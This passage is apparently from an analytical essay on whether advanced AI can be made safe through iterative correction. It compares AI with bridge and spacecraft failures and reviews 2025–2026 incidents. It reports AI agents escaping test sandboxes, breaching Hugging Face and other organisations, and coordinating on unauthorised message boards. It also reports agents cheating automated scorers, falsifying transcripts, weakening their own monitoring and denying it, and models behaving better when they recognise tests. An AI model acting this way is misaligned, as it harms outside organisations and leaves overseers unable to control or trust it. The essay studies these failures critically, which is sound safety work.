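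The table makes a single dramatic test seem less certain to happen. People might avoid the first situation by spreading power widely and keeping defences strong. But the AI systems that guard against one rogue system could become dangerous together, and a war or natural disaster could give many of them a reason to seek power at once. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening, and that more critical tries may follow the first.

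The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Some commenters complained that Yudkowsky's critics kept rebutting the claim that people can't learn anything beforehand, when he had asked whether they can learn enough. Others replied that the real dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and that the post doesn't settle it.

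Suppose a future AI could have 20 fatal faults, and 19 of them appear in harmless form in weaker systems, where developers correct them. The developers still fail if the last fault appears only in a system too powerful to stop. They would be much better off if that fault also appeared in a weaker system, or if it took several years to do its damage.

One commenter distinguishes a critical try from a deadline. If an asteroid is ten years away, engineers may have time to send one mission, see the result and send another. If they plan to stop it with a shield close to the Earth, they can't see how well the shield works until the asteroid arrives. Extra time lets them repeat the missions, but it helps much less with the shield unless they find something similar to test it on.

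### Could people find the cause and fix it?

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with Apollo 1, the NASA spacecraft whose cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal on 27 January 1967, killing all three crew members. Investigators identified the probable cause as a wire near a leaky coolant pipe. The movement of a door had worn away the wire's insulation. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained flammable materials. The crew couldn't open the hatch until they had released the cabin's pressure, and the controls for that were behind the fire. NASA rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

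Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. They give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which it had apparently contributed to psychosis and suicide.

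Their comparison makes NASA's diagnosis sound a little more decisive than it was. The investigators identified only the probable source of the fire, but they understood why it spread and why the crew couldn't get out. Engineers could therefore make the cabin safer by reducing the oxygen, using fewer flammable materials and improving the hatch, whichever wire had started the fire. As with the Millennium Bridge, they understood the problem well enough to see why the repair should work.

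AI developers sometimes know what caused a failure. In Epic's sepsis tool, people could point to a specific input that had spoiled the tests. A large language model is much harder to diagnose, because its inner workings come from training and aren't chosen one by one by developers. In 2026, OpenAI went beyond retraining its long-running model and added new tests and monitors that could intervene if the model misbehaved again. Monitoring, a bit like a shock absorber, can limit the damage from a fault nobody fully understands. But nobody can yet calculate how much monitoring a more capable model will need, the way Arup could calculate how much damping the worst possible crowd would require.

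A fix can also come too late. Wentworth mentions leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's minds so gradually that the problem became clear only after decades of widespread use. A sudden jump in capability, by contrast, might leave no time to respond. Harms replies that watchful developers could notice the jump and shut the system down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow human organisations to limit how fast everything moves, but AI Futures Project rejects this claim. A gradual increase in capability would help developers only if they were willing to pause while they looked for the cause.

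### Where a bridge is a poor comparison

An AI model might detect signs of a test and behave differently, which a bridge can't do. When Arup sent volunteers across the north span, the steel behaved as it would have with no instruments attached. Carlsmith thinks an especially important question is whether AI systems will actively work against attempts to learn about their motives. In an exchange with Wentworth, Harms suggests making a model believe that nobody is watching, but he concedes that the imitation of unobserved conditions would never be perfect.

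Training can cause a similar problem even in a model that doesn't know it is being observed. If Wentworth is right about human feedback, repeated rounds of training push an AI's faults towards the places where its raters overlook them, whereas cracks in a bridge don't move to where inspectors forget to look.

A bridge also fails in one place, as the Tacoma deck did when it fell into the water. Carlsmith describes how an AI system might leave its developer's computers, copy itself and seek power on machines in another country. In these respects, the bridge comparison makes iterative correction look easier than it would be for advanced AI.

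In other respects, the comparison with bridges makes correction by iteration look harder than it is for AI. Arup had only one Millennium Bridge to work on and kept it closed for 20 months. An AI developer can make identical copies of a model and put them in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. These copies have the same weaknesses as the original, whereas Farquharson's wind-tunnel model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge might have lacked a weakness of the real bridge.

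If 3,000 independent and realistic tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That rate may still be too high for a system that people use a million times a day, since it allows up to about 1,000 failures daily. But no bridge engineer could run nearly as many full-scale tests. Developers can also roll a model back to an earlier version, which OpenAI now lists among the safeguards that should accompany deployment.

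Every copy of an AI model has the same faults. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s that spread through machines running Microsoft Windows, and warn that a weakness in one widely used AI model could affect every product built on it. Rolling the model back would stop new copies from making the same mistake, but it wouldn't recover money that earlier copies had already sent or secrets they had already published.

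Thousands of tests are also less informative if the model can tell they are tests. If all 3,000 share some feature that gives them away, they may provide little more evidence about real use than a single test. Developers can vary the tests and compare the results with what the model does in limited real use, but they can't safely recreate the situation that matters most, in which the model really could take control.

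## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

By late 2026, supporters and critics of iterative correction had real AI failures to argue about as well as hypothetical ones. Society survived all the real failures, but developers dealt with them at very different speeds. OpenAI withdrew one faulty model within three days, while some other failures stayed out of public view for months.

### A flattering update, withdrawn in three days

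On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas. On 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release. But the standard test results looked good, people in a small trial liked the model, and none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI thought the update had weakened a check on flattery, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards.

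Users noticed the extreme flattery immediately, and OpenAI could quickly undo it because it still had the earlier version. But the repair was shallow, like clearing the crowd off the Millennium Bridge without fitting the shock absorbers. Yudkowsky and Soares still cited sycophancy as an unsolved problem that August.

### Two months of signs before Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that each work through a task alone on a computer. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

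*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

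OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | 60 before |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and activity on a message board | 46 before |
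| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board | 3 before |
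| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack and told Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | 10 after |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

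OpenAI was also slightly lucky to find out when it did. On 19 July an alert flagged the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, but at first nothing connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind, and the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server, so the companies would probably have found the connection eventually. But if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it.

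### A clear warning that people did not act on

The early signs at OpenAI resembled the later failure much more closely than the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's bouncing resembled the twisting that destroyed it. By the end of May, agents had passed messages to each other and reached the internet without permission, and one had searched Hugging Face for a file it needed. Anyone who knew this in June had good reason to worry about a failure like the one in July.

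There was probably enough lead time too. OpenAI had 46 days from the first sighting by its staff, and stopping a test takes much less time than rebuilding a bridge. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. But even without the monitor, people had already seen enough to stop the tests.

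The signs did not reach the people who could put them together. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The on-call staff on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board but let the test continue. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), an account of a lawsuit by the state of California, says OpenAI took the suspicious activity to be part of the evaluation. Normalization of deviance is especially easy in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be attacking something.

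The repair of 5 and 6 July failed much as the Comet's modifications had. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Rebuilding the damaged service had incidentally erased the old message board, but the agents still tended to look for another way to communicate.

Everyone involved was able to recover from the attack. OpenAI's report says agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. California's complaint says the repair kept the company's security team busy for two weeks.

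### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI blames a combination of cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication and a tendency for agents to adopt each other's goals. Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

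Training may have made the behaviour worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on, and that training had rewarded this.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. But the agents' written reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Someone predicting the agents' behavior from what they could gain would have concluded that they had no reason to attack.

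OpenAI puts more weight than Wijk and colleagues do on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for the repair. OpenAI could keep the answers out of reach if the agents mainly wanted those, but agents that mainly wanted to fool the scorer might go after anything that could tell them how it works.

When OpenAI later tested the safeguards it uses for customers, it found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for ordinary users but less helpful for hacking tests, where OpenAI removes some safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous.

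OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible rule, and a similar one agreed in advance could have kept people off the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

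### Failures that stayed hidden for longer

Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack because it damaged their own systems. Other failures took longer to become known. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but the models had internet access by mistake. Hindustan Times reports that one model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which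 an earlier model had read a user's personal information.

These delays end at different points, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly developers noticed each fault:

| Incident | Start | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 9 days |
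| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | About 3 months or more |

Millions of people were using GPT-4o and could see that it was flattering them. But a government department or a small business may not know that a visitor to its website is an AI agent, or that the agent has done anything wrong. If nobody outside the company complains, the developer has to find the problem in its own records.

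OpenAI sometimes knew about an incident long before the public did. Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two further incidents that the company rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened.

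California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae, the complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had disclosed only 27 of these cases. If that is right, the public knew about roughly a third of them. No court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that it had notified affected organisations and commissioned an independent report.

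A larger count of incidents could partly be good news, because a developer that looks harder will find more of them even if nothing has got worse, just as closer inspection of dams finds more leaks. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The same problem affects counts for the whole industry. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents per day in the 30 days to 7 August, Hindustan Times reports. That is only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, and more people were using agents and watching for trouble by then. Without knowing how many agents were running, nobody can tell from these figures whether each one had become more or less likely to misbehave.

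### Two pauses and a fault that returned

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI patched the routes the agents had used, locked away the model that had driven the attack, and paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it strengthened its research systems. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

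On 20 September, 23 days later, a model in training reached the internet again. OpenAI had removed live internet access and given its models a stored copy of the web to practise on. The model used a configuration error to get past these restrictions and contact an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

This failure was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI responded much faster. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI dates its pause in training and testing its most advanced models to the same day. The company announced the pause on 25 September. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed that day that its agents had interacted with several United States government websites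 in unexpected ways.

Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, while California says in its complaint that it lasted five. OpenAI seems to count from the escape on 20 September, and the state from the announcement on 25 September. The public did not hear about the restart until 23 October.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environment. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's more reassuring finding that the agents had no trivial way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now reserves computing power for more of these tests.

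This resembles Arup's testing of its Millennium Bridge repair much more than the two-day repair in July did. But OpenAI can test its defences only with the models it already has, and the next model it trains behind those defences may be better at finding weaknesses.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites it as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. This is probably the best example in the record of iterative correction working as its supporters hope, because OpenAI found the fault in tests, before customers had the model, and shelved the release in response.

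On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to make its models resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads). If so, a fix for one fault helped cause another, as some investigators feared the deflectors at Tacoma would have done.

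OpenAI had already proposed a stricter condition for continuing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that equally rigorous arguments will be hard to make for AI because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

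### Are warnings becoming harder to see?

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can make its developers think it has improved. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI found some evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or hiding that it had broken a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

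But after the training, the model's written reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers then raised and lowered their models' awareness of being tested, and found that the more aware a model was, the fewer covert actions it took. Some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising tests, though the study could not show how much.

The warning that tests provide could fade even if a model remained just as dangerous. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test and in 0.5% when it does. If it recognises half of its tests, its developers will measure a rate of 5.25%. If the next version has the same two rates but recognises 95% of its tests, they will measure just under 1%, even though it still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

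Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, which might reveal what it is about to do. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor. In its November post, the company explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. The same monitor will therefore catch less cheating if newer models leave such intentions out more often.

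Agents have also interfered with the records people use to check them. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them. The cases were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But people were also reading those transcripts, and a false record can mislead an investigator even if it was meant for the scorer.

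Two reports in October gave further reason to worry. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

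These are early signs of the hidden faults that Wentworth fears. But concealment doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the danger before July, because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", and others called the activity unethical. OpenAI's monitors could have caught much of this, but the company wasn't running them on that test.

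OpenAI now monitors most uses of its most advanced models, so it can see more than it could in July. But the share of behaviour that developers monitor can rise while each fault becomes harder to spot. If a monitor catches 90% of faults but covers only half of a company's tests, it finds 45% of them. Covering every test with a monitor that catches 60% would be an improvement, but if that rate fell below 45%, the company would find fewer faults than it did at the start.

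### Ordinary faults or loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, as well as letting agents into Hugging Face. These events had so far been confined to computer systems, he said, but something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

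The technical report supports a narrower version of Russell's claim about infrastructure. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and much of what was connected to it, but OpenAI says they did not affect its products or customer data. This was still a serious loss of control, because OpenAI had not authorised the access and found out about it only after an alert.

Others describe the same events as ordinary engineering faults. An engineer at Hugging Face who helped write its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because he thinks it makes software sound human and obscures the important issues. On this view, OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, left them a way out and did not watch them, and it can correct all three mistakes.

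It is reasonable not to attribute malice to the agents, but they can be dangerous without it, just as the wind that brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had no motives. Iterative correction depends on whether people can notice the behaviour, stop it and prevent it from happening again.

A scientific panel set up by the United Nations defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In July, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for several days. Once it realised what was happening, it could stop them, though not all at once. It reported that it had shut down all use of the model family by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

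Both readings can therefore be right about July. People lost control and then regained it, which makes the incident different from a first critical try. The readings still differ on what happens as models become more capable.

If these are ordinary faults, incidents should become smaller and developers should catch them sooner, even with stronger models. The September escape fits this, since OpenAI paused the same day and far less went wrong than in July. If people are gradually losing control, agents should keep finding new routes faster than developers can close them, and more of their behaviour should go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents did find weaknesses in nearly every remaining connection, even after the company had spent weeks strengthening its systems. Two escapes in a little over two months are too few to establish a trend either way.

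OpenAI's response is also mixed evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would ignore or misread a warning shot. The attack on Hugging Face made headlines around the world and led to a lawsuit. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and named misaligned models as part of the cause. But it restarted its largest training run less than seven weeks after the attack, and another model got out about three weeks after that.

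Most of the evidence on both sides comes from the developers. Wijk and colleagues were independent, but they were a team of only three and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They did not examine the escapes in May or check whether the company's repairs would work. METR wants outside investigators to trace the causes of serious incidents and judge the planned countermeasures. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

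OpenAI took a step in that direction in November, when it opened a pilot programme giving Apollo Research, METR and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems (Inc. Russia, 2026). Apollo can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. By contrast, the engineers who investigated the Comet could take apart any wreckage the navy recovered, and de Havilland could not choose which pieces they saw.
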